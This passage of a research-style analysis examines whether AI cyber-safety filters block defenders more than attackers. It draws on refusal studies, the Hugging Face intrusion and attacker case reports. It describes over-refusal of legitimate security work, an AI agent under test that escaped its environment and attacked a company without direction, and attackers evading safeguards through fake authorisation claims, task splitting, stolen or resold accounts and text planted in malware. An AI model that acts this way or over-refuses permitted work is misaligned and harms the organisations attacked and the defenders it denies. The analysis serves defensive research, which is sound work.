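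These logs partly support Bianco's premise. They suggest that filters do little to slow attackers, but because the filters fail rather than because attackers have switched to other models. The logs can't show what share of attackers use each kind of model, since Talos collected them from applications such as Claude Code, Codex and Gemini, which mostly rely on hosted models.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes attackers who went to some trouble to use Claude. One hacktivist ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen API keys, the codes that give a customer's software access to a model, and broke into at least 14 of 42 targets. Affiliates of the extortion group ShinyHunters used one victim's key for about three weeks to attack other organisations.

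An attacker might steal a key even if a free, downloadable model could do the same work. Anthropic notes that the victim pays for the computing, the activity appears to come from the victim, and the thief can resell the key. Better evidence that attackers value stronger models comes from a Russian-speaking criminal who attacked roughly thirty AI companies in about four days. The attacker's stated goal was access to an unreleased Claude model, and every attempt failed.

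All the cyber cases in the report involved Haiku, Sonnet or Opus models, and Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on Fable or Mythos. Stricter filters may explain this, but Fable 5 was generally available for only just over two of the nine months covered. Anthropic may also have missed some misuse. It chose the cases because they were notable, so they don't show what typical attackers do.

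Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) similarly describes attackers using automated sign-ups and intermediaries to get anonymous premium access to hosted models, and state-linked groups using Gemini for vulnerability research. Infosecurity Magazine's *Nation-State Hackers Embrace Gemini AI for Malicious Campaigns, Google Finds* reports Google's finding that Xanthorox, a criminal service advertised as a private, self-hosted AI, actually ran on several commercial products, including Gemini.

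However, each company sees mainly its own platform. Google also found a zero-day exploit that criminals had almost certainly developed with an AI model, but it didn't believe the model was Gemini. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that attackers may use different models at different points in an operation. If so, they may already be doing what Bianco recommends to defenders, which is to send only the refused requests to a less restricted model.

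There are also signs that attackers are moving towards open-weight models. In June, a security consultant told Axios that hackers on Russian-language forums were discussing how easily GLM-5.2's safeguards could be bypassed (*China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat*, 2026). The same month, the Russian site SecurityLab ran a headline saying that hackers were boycotting ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini en masse (Antipov, 2026). Forum talk and a headline are weak evidence compared with logs of actual attacks, but attackers who run their own models leave fewer traces to study.

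### How far behind open-weight models are

Attackers lose little by switching to open-weight models if those models are nearly as good. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put their lag behind the frontier at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025.

The lower figure comes from 70 short tasks in areas such as reverse engineering and exploitation. GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as Opus 4.6, from February, at every level of difficulty. The higher figure comes from a simulated company network with a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far through the attack as Opus 4.5, from November 2025. CAISI also rated GLM-5.2's cyber capabilities as level with Opus 4.6's, and found that its safeguards allow it to help develop exploits.

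Open-weight models were also cheaper. At the developers' listed prices, a full-length run on the simulated network cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese model. But open-weight models can still hinder responders by refusing tasks. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally did so, mainly in reverse engineering, until the testers tried again.

A model that lags by a few months can be much less capable. Two closed models released in April, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, showed some of the largest gains AISI had seen, and GLM-5.2 matched models from before those gains. In Anthropic's Firefox test, Mythos 5 built a working exploit about ten times as often as Opus 4.8. If GLM-5.2 also performs about as well as Opus 4.6 on that test, an attacker limited to GLM-5.2 would probably succeed no more often than one using Opus 4.8.

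The gap may have narrowed since. In August, Z.ai, the developer of GLM-5.2, warned that its next model, GLM-5.3, was so good at finding and exploiting flaws that the company would hold back the weights for two weeks while it strengthened the safeguards (Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026)).

The gap matters more for some tasks than others. eWeek's *Z.ai’s GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* (2026) reports that independent tests found GLM-5.2 competitive at some kinds of vulnerability detection and security investigation, but didn't show that it matches Mythos at generating exploits. So filters probably deny attackers very little by blocking log analysis, but may deny them a lot by blocking exploit development on the strongest models.

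### Why alternatives matter for both sides

OpenAI conceded in its April action plan that attackers don't need the most advanced models to do real damage. But a stronger model can add to the damage they could do with an unfiltered one, and only that added damage counts as the harm from a miss. Likewise, the harm from a false block is only what the defender loses by using the next best tool.

The table applies this to the earlier example, where the blocking threshold was a likelihood ratio of 10 and a request from the shared pool had a ratio of 12. It assumes that refused users can get some share of the stronger model's help elsewhere.

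| Help attackers get elsewhere | Help defenders get elsewhere | Threshold | Pool request |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 10 | Block |
| 80% | None | 50 | Answer |
| 80% | 20% | 40 | Answer |
| 80% | 80% | 10 | Block |

Attackers' access to good alternatives therefore justifies looser filters only if defenders can't use those alternatives equally well. Bianco says most defenders can't, which strengthens the case for looser filters. If defenders follow his advice and set up their own models, that case weakens, although they also need the provider's help less.

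Defenders who depend on open-weight models will want better ones, and attackers can download those too. The Next Web points out that a company can fix a hosted model after someone bypasses its safeguards, but nobody can recall weights once they are public. Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, replies that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more.

### Who stays behind

A small business with no security staff is unlikely to host a large model or maintain a rerouting system. It will keep using a hosted model, and it may be worse off as other defenders leave, much as unvetted users are worse off when others pass vetting.

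In the earlier example, blocking the shared pool made sense only if a miss was more than about 833 times as bad as a false block. If half the pool's legitimate requests move to self-hosted models and the attackers stay, the figure falls to about 417. A company that considers a miss 500 times as bad should then answer the pool's requests before the move and block them afterwards. If half the attackers leave as well, the figure stays at about 833. The evidence that many attackers still want hosted models makes the first case plausible.

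The provider would also lose examples of legitimate security work to test its classifiers on, and some of the customers most likely to complain about false refusals.

### Measuring the net effect on defence

Bianco advises organisations to start by auditing their refusal rate, which would show how often filters interrupt defenders but not how much harm the interruptions do. To measure that harm, an organisation would also need to record each refused task, how long it took to finish another way and whether the result was correct. Comparing vetted and unvetted accounts would show how much of the problem verification already solves.

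The most useful figure about attackers would be how often they give up, reword the request or change models after a refusal, and how often the attack then succeeds. The Talos study gives individual cases, but a count across all its logs could provide this figure. Police and incident responders who seize attackers' machines could add evidence about attackers who host their own models.

An experiment could directly measure how much filters reduce successful attacks and how many hours they add to containing one. Researchers could randomly assign professional testers to attack copies of the same network with a filtered hosted model, the same model without filters, or the best open-weight model. They could then assign responders the same three options for investigating the resulting break-ins. To combine the two results, researchers would also need to estimate how much damage an intruder does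 in each additional hour.

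## Do forensic and offensive requests look the same to a classifier?

The first disagreement is a factual one, about whether responders' requests usually differ from attackers' in a way a classifier can detect. The case for judging content is strongest if they do. If both groups send the same requests, the case is strongest for vetting people, watching accounts or running one's own model.

*Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (2026) points out that responders and attackers may ask for different things once they have a piece of malware, even though the submitter's role can't be identified from the malware itself. Only evidence about real requests can show whether what they ask for differs.

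### Refusals at a cyber defence competition

Campbell and colleagues studied requests from real defenders at the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, where student teams protect live systems against professional attackers. They analysed 2,390 single-turn conversations with three models from 2024. Every prompt came from a defender, so every refusal was a false refusal.

The models refused 12.2% of the prompts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5%, GPT-4o 10.2% and Llama 3.3, an open-weight model from Meta, 6.6%. Refusal rates also varied greatly by task.

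| Task | Share refused |
|---|---|
| System hardening (making a machine's settings safer) | 43.8% |
| Malware analysis | 34.3% |
| Vulnerability assessment | 22.7% |
| Incident response | 18.9% |
| Log analysis | 0% |

Prompts that contained any of 11 offensive-security words, such as "exploit", "payload" or "shell", were refused 30.5% of the time, compared with 11.2% for other prompts. Prompts that claimed authorization were also refused more often than those that didn't, at 21.8% compared with 11.6%. Prompts with both had the highest refusal rate, 50%.

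To test whether claims of authorization caused the refusals, Campbell and colleagues had prompts rewritten without those claims, and the refusal rate fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. Their published example makes this less convincing, because the rewrite changed more than the claim of authorization. A student wanted a program to try default passwords on every web application on the network "to train our cyber athletes", and the rewrite changed that purpose to improving "our skills". Some of the drop may also be chance, because a model can refuse a prompt once and answer it the next time.

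The same example shows how the study defines a legitimate request. The student was taking part in a lawful competition, but the requested program is an attack tool. A model following a sensible content policy might refuse to write it, and the study would still count that refusal as a failure.

### Why keywords explain so few refusals

Campbell and colleagues then trained simple classifiers to predict which prompts the models had refused. One used only embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a language model computes from texts so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. This classifier had an area under the ROC curve (AUC) of 0.827, where guessing would score 0.5. Another classifier, which used only whether a prompt contained offensive words or claims of authorization, scored 0.572.

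Refused prompts also tended to be close in meaning. Among the ten prompts nearest in meaning to a refused one, 32.7% were also refused, compared with 12.3% of those nearest to an answered one. Campbell and colleagues conclude that the models refuse prompts that are close in meaning to harmful material, and don't just react to particular words.

An offensive word can nearly triple a prompt's risk of refusal, even though the keyword score is low. The published rates imply that only about 5% of the prompts, or roughly 125, contained one of the 11 offensive words. At a refusal rate of 30.5%, those prompts account for about 38 of the 291 refusals. The other 250 or so refusals were for prompts with none of the words, so the words are no help in predicting most refusals.

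The embedding result concerns prompts that the models refused, which were not necessarily malicious. It shows that the models refuse prompts based on their meaning and wrongly refuse some defenders, but it doesn't rule out a more accurate way to separate defensive prompts from malicious ones.

### What a sample without attackers leaves out

The competition data give a false refusal rate of 12.2% but no detection rate, because the sample included no attackers. The likelihood ratio of a refusal is therefore unknown. It would be about 7 if the models refused 90% of attackers' requests on the same subjects. If they refused only 12.2%, the ratio would be 1 and refusals would not help identify attackers.

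The refusal labels are also rough, because Campbell and colleagues detected refusals by searching the answers for set phrases, including "potentially malicious". A complete and correct answer about an infected file could easily contain that phrase and count as a refusal. This probably inflates the refusal figure for malware analysis more than it inflates most of the others.

Three members of the team checked 200 answers by hand and judged 35% to be refusals, but the phrase search had marked 50%. Campbell and colleagues therefore treat their published rates as upper bounds. However, the search marked only 12.2% of all answers, so the 200 must have included a much higher share of apparent refusals than the full set. The reported 80% agreement implies that 65 of the 100 marked answers were real refusals and that the search missed five refusals among the other 100. If those error rates hold for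 the full set, the true refusal rate is about 12.3%, because the missed refusals nearly offset the wrongly marked answers. The overall rate may therefore be right, even though about a third of the marked answers were not refusals.

The way tasks were labeled explains the 0% for log analysis in the table. Each prompt went into the first category whose keywords it matched, and log analysis came last. A question about a log from a "compromised" server counted as incident response, and one that mentioned malware counted as malware analysis. The log analysis category therefore held only questions without such words. This makes the 0% weak evidence about logs full of an intruder's commands, which are the logs responders most need to read.

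The study is also partly out of date, because it measured refusals that came mostly from the models' training. Providers have since moved much of the job of refusing requests to separate classifiers. In tests that Saebo and colleagues ran in 2026, provider filters and fallbacks caused nearly all the refusals by closed models.

### Newer tests that change one thing at a time

Keeping the material fixed and varying the request shows more directly what a filter reacts to. Saebo and colleagues did this with 430 pieces of vulnerable software. They asked each model to explain a flaw in the software, write a proof of concept and write an exploit, each time in a fresh conversation. The next table gives the refusal rates for explanations and exploits, derived from their published figures.

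| Model | Explanations refused | Exploits refused |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 1% | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | about 24% | 100% |
| Opus 5.5 | about 49% | 100% |

Astra's decision to refuse depended almost entirely on what the user wanted done with the software. Of its 865 refusals, 863 came before the model had done any work. So a filter can distinguish a request for an explanation from a request for an exploit, even when both concern the same flawed program. Not every filter does this, and Opus 5.5 refused nearly half of the requests for an explanation.

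The comparison isn't perfectly matched, because the exploit prompts described the flaw and the explanation prompts did not. It also contains no logs or malware, and an analyst who asks about a program's source code isn't submitting anything an attacker wrote.

*Same Request, Different Boundary* (Yang, Hong and colleagues, 2026) used real questions from Security StackExchange, a public question-and-answer site. Three experts sorted 150 questions equally into benign, ambiguous and high-risk groups. On a smaller set of 75 questions, eight models, including three from OpenAI and two from Anthropic, fully answered the benign questions in 199 of 200 cases and the ambiguous and high-risk ones in 246 of 400. Plainly harmless security questions therefore now seem to cause few refusals.

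But these labels also come from the content. In one question from the high-risk group, which the experts thought a model should refuse, someone asked whether a password-guessing tool could make its attempts seem to come from many addresses. The person said they were testing their own website, which may well have been true. This test would count a refusal as correct, whereas the competition study would count it as an error.

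Conversation history also mattered. When Yang and colleagues inserted two invented refusals of the same question into the conversation before asking it, full answers to ambiguous questions fell from 75.3% to 57.8%. Benign questions were almost unaffected. A responder who repeats a refused question in the same conversation may therefore be less likely to get a full answer than one who starts a new conversation.

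*MobileCybench* (Zhang, Huang et al., 2026) tested five AI agents on finding flaws in 13 Android apps and building exploits for them in a test environment. Two of the agents used Claude models with Anthropic's verified access for security work. Opus 4.8 still refused in 25.0% of its runs and Opus 5 in 42.4%, while the available transcripts of the other three agents contained no refusals. Verified access had evidently not turned off all the content checks.

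When the agents had only the compiled app, Opus 4.8 refused 34.6% of the tasks that called for a malicious phone app and 4.3% of those that called for a script to attack the app's server. The purpose was the same in both cases, so the difference must come from the technical form of the work. Opus 5 refused the two kinds of task at nearly the same rates, 46.2% and 43.5%.

Some models have relied on features much shallower than technical form, which can be reasonable to react to. Jones and colleagues gave eight models from 2025 and early 2026 the same web flaws to exploit under different visible addresses. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused every task when harmless practice pages appeared under a real organisation's address, but it never refused in a harder setting built from real websites. Across all eight models, the agent examined its surroundings and then refused in only 18 of 800 runs in that harder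 setting.

All these tests show that filters and models respond to details of the content, not just to the topic of hacking. They don't show what happens when the attack material comes in a file and the user wants to understand it.

### The Hugging Face investigation

Hugging Face faced that situation in July 2026. An AI agent broke into its systems through a malicious dataset that made a processing machine run the intruder's code. The agent then collected passwords and access keys and moved through several internal clusters, or groups of linked machines.

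Hugging Face published its first account of the attack on 16 July without knowing which model was responsible. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI revealed on 21 July that its own models were involved. The agent was being tested on its hacking abilities and, according to Saebo and colleagues, attacked Hugging Face without any human direction. Willison calls the incident OpenAI's "accidental cyberattack".

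The investigators had a log of more than 17,000 events. They wanted to build a timeline, list the indicators of compromise and the credentials the intruder had touched, and separate real damage from the intruder's decoy activity. They set up AI agents to read the whole log, at first using leading models from commercial providers.

The providers' guardrails blocked the requests, which Hugging Face attributes to the material it had to submit: large amounts of real attack commands, exploit code and traces of the intruder's command and control system. The team switched to GLM-5.2 on its own machines and finished in hours what would usually have taken days. The switch also kept the stolen credentials in the log from leaving the company.

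Hugging Face released a detailed reconstruction of the intrusion on 27 July. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* breaks down the reconstruction's roughly 17,600 actions by day.

| Date | Actions | Main activity |
|---|---|---|
| 9 July | 3,779 | Escape from the test environment; command and control |
| 10 July | 1,135 | Reconnaissance |
| 11 July | 7,677 | Moving through the clusters and network |
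| 12 July | 3,892 | Internal network and source code systems |
| 13 July | 1,130 | Data theft, keeping access, cleaning up |

Cutting the log into smaller pieces would not have helped much, because almost every piece records a step in an attack. The reconstruction groups the actions into about 6,280 clusters of related steps. If the investigators had sent one request per cluster, and a classifier had flagged 6.7% of them, the rate at which Google's Gemini probe flagged short security questions, about 420 requests would have been blocked. The real rate would probably have been higher, because these requests would have included the intruder's commands, which ordinary security questions don't contain.

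This log was also hard to classify because of its source. According to the passage quoted in skybrian-links' *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, the investigators recovered the actions from the agent's own logs. An AI agent normally chooses each command by reading a record of its earlier commands and their results. The record an attacking agent reads during a break-in may therefore be nearly the same text as the record an investigator submits afterwards. A classifier trained to catch the agent is likely to flag the investigator too, unless it gives weight to what each of them asks for next.

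One blocked investigation doesn't establish Hugging Face's conclusion that the guardrails "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker". The guardrails misjudged this responder, but they might still treat most responders differently from most attackers. The account doesn't give the number or wording of the blocked requests, so we can't tell whether different instructions would have got through. It also doesn't name the providers. An OpenAI model carried out the attack, but that doesn't mean OpenAI's filters blocked the investigation.

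Anthropic lists log analysis and incident response as benign uses. If one of the blocks came from Anthropic, it was an error under the company's own rules or part of its safety margin. The list sorts requests by what the user is doing, but according to Hugging Face, the guardrails reacted to the file's contents.

### Cues left in a forensic request

A log full of attack commands is only part of the request. The next table lists common forensic material and the features a content-only classifier could still use to tell it apart from offensive requests.

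| Material | Resemblance to an attack | Possible sign of forensic work |
|---|---|---|
| Log of an intruder's commands | Contains the commands word for word | Times and results of past commands; a request for a timeline |
| Malware sample | Is attack code | A request to describe the code without changing it |
| Exploit code from a hacked server | Shows how to break in | A question about which flaw it used and whether it worked |
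| Command and control address | Belongs to the attacker's system | A request for a rule that detects or blocks it |
| Exposed passwords | Would be useful to any thief | A request for the accounts that need new passwords |

The most useful cue is how the requested output differs from the input. In most of the work at Hugging Face, the input was attack material and the output was a description of it. An offensive request is more likely to ask for something an attacker can use, such as the next command, a repaired program or a password to try. A description such as a timeline is of little use to an intruder, who already knows what happened.

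An example with invented numbers shows how much such a cue could change the decision. Suppose a log like this is 100 times as likely to come from an attacker as from a legitimate user. That ratio is above the blocking threshold of 10 from the earlier examples, so a classifier using only the log should block it. Suppose also that 40% of the legitimate users who submit such a log ask for a timeline, but only 1% of the attackers do.

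likelihood ratio for log and request together = 100 × (0.01 ÷ 0.40) = 2.5

The classifier should therefore allow the model to answer. But if 20% of the attackers and 5% of the legitimate users ask which passwords in the log still work, the ratio for that request is 100 × 4, or 400, and the classifier should block it. This multiplication doesn't assume that the log and the request are independent, because the percentages describe only people who have already submitted such a log. The gain depends on the two groups asking for different things, as the total variation limit requires.

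Some forensic requests would fail this test. A list of every credential the intruder touched helps the responder decide which passwords to change, but it would also help a thief who had the log. An intruder could use a list of indicators of compromise to work out which traces to remove. Even a finished report can look like offensive material. Willison remarks that Hugging Face's reconstruction "doubles as a crash-course in modern adversarial security approaches". A classifier that checks a model's output might well stop the model halfway through writing such a report.

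The past tense is a weaker sign of forensic work than the requested output. Campbell (2026), in *AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders*, reports that the models in the competition study seemed somewhat more willing to help when a student described damage that had already happened. The post gives no figures, and the effect disappeared once the prompt contained attack vocabulary or a claim of authorization. An attacker can also reword any request in the past tense, but asking for a forensic output such as a timeline would give them only that output.

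A classifier also has to detect the cue, which in an investigation run by agents may be one sentence asking for a timeline above thousands of lines of attack commands. One design that Kramár and colleagues tested on Gemini used the highest score anywhere in the text, so the sentence would not affect its result. The classifier needs to process the instruction and the log together and treat the log as material for the task. It must also resist prompt injection, since the intruder could have planted a request for a timeline in the log.

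### When a refusal points to a vulnerability

A refusal meant to keep a model from helping attackers can also alert defenders to a problem. CrowdStrike's *When AI Guardrails Expose Vulnerabilities*, from October 2026, calls this Guardrail-Based Vulnerability Discovery. If a model reviews a program without trouble until a guardrail stops it at one function, a defender has a reason to inspect that function.

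Refusals can help locate flaws only if they are more common on flawed code than on sound code. Suppose 20 of a program's 1,000 functions have a serious flaw, and a guardrail stops the review of 60% of the flawed functions and 5% of the others. It would stop 12 flawed functions and 49 sound ones. About one refusal in five would involve a flawed function, which is about ten times the rate from picking functions at random.

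A guardrail that behaved this way would be responding to technical content. The defender's instructions stay the same from one function to the next, so the difference in the guardrail's behavior must come from the code or from what the model begins to write about it. This would support Segal and colleagues' view that technical content can guide a decision even when the stated purpose is ignored.

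An attacker and a defender reviewing the same program would get the same refusal at the same function, so the refusal would not be evidence that the guardrail is sensitive to purpose. The guardrail would withhold the explanation of the flaw but show both of them roughly where to look. The refusal would also tend to stop the defender's review at the places where help matters most.

How much a refusal reveals about the code also depends on the filter. In the tests by Saebo and colleagues, Astra refused every proof of concept and every exploit, so its refusals contain no information about the code. Opus 4.8 processed almost 247,000 tokens on average before a refusal, and in eight of the refused tasks it had already left a working proof of concept or exploit in its files. A late refusal from such a model could well mean that it was close to producing one or already had. But it is a poor guide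 to how serious the flaw is, since Opus 4.8 refused low-risk proofs of concept more often than high-risk ones.

All the software in those tests had a known flaw, so the results can't show how often the same filters block work on sound code. That would be easy to measure, because Saebo and colleagues already use patched versions of many of the programs to check whether an exploit depends on the flaw. Someone could send the same review request with the vulnerable and patched versions and count the refusals for each.

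### A test with the sender known

To answer the main question, researchers would need requests from both groups, each labeled with who sent it and why. The requests should concern material from real break-ins, including logs, malware and exploit code. The responders who handled each case could supply the requests they made. Offensive requests about similar material could come from banned accounts and attackers' seized machines. If there are too few of these, professional testers could play the intruder and write the requests that would best advance the attack.

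AI companies are best placed to run this test because they have records of both banned and vetted accounts. The pairs of similar prompts that Segal and colleagues collected would help design it, but the ratings of those prompts don't account for intent, so they can't replace labels of who sent each prompt.

A small version could separate sensitivity to the file from sensitivity to the request. The table shows how two simple classifiers would treat four combinations of file and request.

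| Log | Request | Desired decision | Classifier that reacts to attack material in the file | Classifier that reacts to the requested output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack log | Timeline | Answer | Block | Answer |
| Attack log | Next command to run | Block | Block | Block |
| Ordinary log | Timeline | Answer | Answer | Answer |
| Ordinary log | Exploit for the server | Block | Answer | Block |

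The blocks at Hugging Face are consistent with a classifier that reacts to the file, while Astra's results on vulnerable software are consistent with one that reacts to the requested output. Nobody has published results for all four combinations of file and requested output on a single filter.

To find out how well a content-only classifier could do, researchers would have to train a new one on requests labeled by who sent them and test it on break-ins it had not seen. Testing today's filters would not show this. If the new classifier detected 90% of the offensive requests and flagged 5% of the forensic ones, the total variation distance between the two groups would have to be at least about 0.85, and content would be enough to classify most cases. If every serious attempt at such a classifier did little better than chance, that would be strong evidence, though not proof, that the two groups'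 requests are nearly the same.

The test would need to be large. Even if a classifier flagged none of 3,000 independent forensic requests, researchers could say with 95% confidence only that its false positive rate was below about 0.1%. Requests from one investigation resemble each other, so thousands from a single case like Hugging Face's would provide much less evidence than the same number spread over hundreds of cases.

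Forensic and offensive requests are likely to look more alike for some tasks than for others, so researchers should report results for each task separately. Requests for a timeline may come almost entirely from responders, in which case providers could answer them for everyone. Requests to rebuild the intruder's exploit may look the same whether they come from responders or attackers, and providers would then need evidence about the sender to decide whether to answer.

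## Which signals hold up when attackers adapt?

Evidence about the sender is useful only while attackers find it hard to fake. The second disagreement is about which kinds of evidence are hard to fake. Attackers will fake a signal when access to the model is worth the effort, so a signal that works today may stop working once they learn that it counts.

Suppose that, among users who send requests from the shared pool, 20% of legitimate users but only 0.2% of attackers have a vetted account. A vetted account then has a likelihood ratio of 0.01. If attackers steal or buy enough accounts to raise their share to 10%, the ratio becomes 0.5. The company should still answer a pool request from a vetted account, because the combined ratio is 12 × 0.5, or 6, which is below the blocking threshold of 10 in the earlier example. It should block these requests once more than about one in six attackers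 has a vetted account.

### The GTG-1002 campaign

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that the company detected in mid-September 2025 and attributes to GTG-1002, its name for a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and broke into a handful of them. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, while Claude did an estimated 80–90% of the tactical work.

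Stated context failed first, because the operators said they worked for legitimate security firms and convinced Claude that it was helping to test defences. The content of individual requests failed too, because the group's software divided each attack into small technical tasks that looked legitimate in isolation. It gave these to separate Claude agents, which didn't see the wider purpose. The group's tools didn't reveal the attack either, since most were open-source programs that penetration testers also use.

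Anthropic says the campaign's sustained activity eventually triggered detection, but by then the group had already broken into some of its targets. The company spent the next ten days working out the extent of the operation and banning accounts as it found them. Its report doesn't mention any identity check on the operators, so the case provides little evidence about whether one would have stopped them.

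Anthropic doesn't say exactly what alerted it to GTG-1002, but it describes traffic that peaked at several operations per second, with far more data going into Claude than text coming out because Claude was sorting through stolen files. An incident responder's traffic could easily have both features, so speed and volume are signs of automation but don't distinguish attackers from defenders. Hugging Face's investigators, for example, ran AI agents over their whole log, and Anthropic's investigators used Claude extensively to analyse the GTG-1002 data.

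Attackers still commonly claim to be doing authorised testing. In Help Net Security's *Sophos uncovers AI-powered malware lab built for EDR evasion* (2026), a researcher at the security company Sophos says attackers used this pretext in a number of cases over the previous year, including attacks on government bodies in Mexico.

### Stolen, shared and resold accounts

An attacker who takes over someone else's account also gets the owner's identity and history. OALABS Research's *Captured Logs Reveal Hackers Using Claude and Codex to Breach Companies* describes such a case from 2026. The researchers recovered more than 1,000 Claude and Codex sessions from a hacked server, along with evidence of break-ins at 14 or more companies. The attacker's copy of Claude had belonged to a software developer, who had used it for months on website design and other harmless projects. According to Help Net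 Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* (2026), the attacker often gave only vague instructions and let Claude work out the details.

In those sessions, Claude recorded nine policy violations and Codex one, so at most about 1% of sessions had a violation. The attacker presented every request as part of an authorised test, and after a refusal toned down the wording and stressed the authorisation more. OALABS Research also ran into several policy violations while using Claude to build a tool for sorting the attacker's logs. It doesn't say how many sessions that took, so the two rates can't be compared. If the researchers' rate was higher, a block in this case would have been evidence that the user was legitimate.

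Stealing an account with a history of innocent use delays an attacker's detection, but only to a limited extent. Suppose each suspicious request doubles the odds that the user is an attacker, as in the earlier example. An account with no history reaches the blocking threshold of 10 on the fourth such request. An account whose ratio has fallen to 0.1 after months of innocent use reaches it on the seventh, and one with a ratio of 0.001 reaches it on the 14th. The company can shorten the delay by capping the credit an account can build up.

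It can also compare new requests with the owner's usual work. Requests for help breaking into other companies should stand out on a web developer's account, but might not on a penetration tester's. Anthropic's September 2026 report describes a hacktivist who made this comparison harder by mixing their own requests with those of the stolen keys' real owners.

Attackers can buy access to accounts instead of stealing them. Sophos has seen criminals sell access to AI models through shared accounts and brokers, and DomainTools' *SecuritySnack* describes sellers of "aged" accounts and accounts that have already passed an identity check. Some sellers deal in session tokens, the data that keeps a user logged in. Gizmodo explains that someone who copies a token can take over the session without the password or a second factor. OpenAI requires a physical security key for individual vetted accounts,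 but the key protects the login, so it wouldn't by itself stop a thief who copied the token afterwards.

An identity check confirms only who completed it, and someone else may use the account later. Anthropic reports that one criminal group tricked people into completing genuine identity checks and then took over their verified sessions. These checks belonged to other online services, but an AI company's vetting programme would have the same limitation.

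Many buyers of resold access probably aren't attackers. Okta's *Inside the underground market for AI access* points out that people in China can't get direct access to the leading US models, and resellers also attract customers who want a discount. A resold account is therefore good evidence that someone has broken the provider's rules but much weaker evidence of a cyberattack.

Unauthorized users also got past the strictest access controls of early 2026. SiliconANGLE (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that members of a private online forum gained access to Claude Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced its limited release, using the credentials of a member who worked for one of Anthropic's contractors. The group reportedly used the model regularly, though not for cybersecurity, and Fortune (2026) reports that the group still had access when the story came out in April. Anthropic said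 it had no sign that the activity went beyond the contractor's systems.

This case shows that vetting an organisation doesn't control everyone who can use its credentials. Nobody reported an attack, so it doesn't show that vetting fails against attackers. But attackers have a strong incentive to get vetted accounts, which are worth more to them than ordinary ones. Anthropic has seen groups seek restricted models through AI vendors, evaluators and trusted access programmes. It is unknown how often they succeed in taking over accounts vetted for security work.

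### Text planted to trigger refusals

Attackers can also make defenders' requests look more harmful. *Russian hackers plant nuclear weapon prompt in malware* (Markovic, 31 August 2026) reported that the Russia-aligned group UAC-0099 had put a request for help making a nuclear weapon inside a malicious script. The text had no effect when the script ran. The security company ESET, which found it, concluded that the group wanted an AI scanner to refuse the request and stop before it reached the malicious code.

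ESET's *GuardBreaker* (2026) gives the technique its name and describes similar attempts in malicious software packages. It shows that attackers expect their targets to use AI, but reports no success rate.

*Ignore all instructions and read this blog* (Fetterman, 2026), from Cisco Talos, traces text planted to influence AI analysis through 84 malware samples from January 2025 to July 2026. The best techniques moved the AI's analysis in the attacker's favour in about 35% of test runs. That figure covers more than refusals, because some of the text is meant to persuade the AI that the file is harmless.

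*Acoda* (2026) planted text labelled as dangerous in ten code samples and gave each sample to two small code models three times. Each model refused at least once, but in fewer than half of its 30 answers. The planted text also included an instruction not to analyse the code, so the models may have been following that instruction in some of their refusals.

In *Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation*, Guzmán Lorenzo (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.6 on a harmless physics simulation with various additions. Misleading comments, legal threats and text about weapons had no effect in seven tests. But when the added code worked like real malware and was easy to read, Opus 4.6 refused in all three runs, and so did the smaller Haiku 4.5. Opus also refused all five times when the request used security language, even though the file contained no malware.

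These samples are tiny. If the seven tests were repeats of a single test, the true success rate of the planted text could still be as high as 35%. Guzmán Lorenzo also detected refusals by searching for words such as "malware", which a helpful answer might contain. A check of ten answers by hand found no mistakes, however. The tests also predate Fable 5, whose separate classifiers were much stricter at launch than earlier ones, so Opus 4.6's success in ignoring weapons text may not carry over to it.

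Planted text directly attacks the false positive rate, which until now has depended only on the classifier and on what legitimate users happen to send. Let f be the usual false positive rate for analysts' malware requests, a the share of malware samples with planted text, and s the chance that the text causes a refusal. If the text acts independently of the usual errors, then:

new false positive rate = f + (1 − f) × a × s

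Suppose a classifier wrongly flags 5% of legitimate requests, and text planted in a sample triggers a flag on 35% of the legitimate requests it would otherwise pass. The false positive rate rises to 8.3% if one sample in ten has planted text, and to 38% if they all do. The attacker can keep a clean copy for their own requests, so the detection rate stays the same. If that rate is 90%, the likelihood ratio of a flag falls from 18 to about 11 in the first case and to 2.4 in the second.

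Planted text is easier to deal with than the rest of the malware. Fetterman notes that it has to be in plain text to work, so a scanner can always look for it. He自 argues that AI tools should treat text inside a sample as evidence and never as an instruction. An analyst can also delete an inert comment without losing anything useful, which isn't true of the attack commands in a log. Schneier (2026), in *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis*, quotes a June analysis of similar malware that found ordinary pattern matching and behavioural checks still work. If a scanner responds to a refusal by inspecting the file more closely, instead of marking it clean, the planted text works against the attacker.

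Attackers have little reason to give their own AI model a file with text planted to make the model refuse, so a request containing such a file probably comes from an analyst. But if a classifier treated that text as a sign of a legitimate request, attackers could easily add it to their own requests.

### Comparing the four signals

The table's ratings of the four signals are judgements based on the cases and tests so far, since nobody has measured all four on the same attackers.

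| Signal | Cost to fake | When it is available | Legitimate users it fails | Privacy cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content | Low for wording; higher for the output requested | With the request | Responders whose files contain attack material | Low |
| Stated context | Almost none for a claim; higher for proof | With the request; proof takes longer | Honest users whose claims raise suspicion or who can't prove them | Low to medium |
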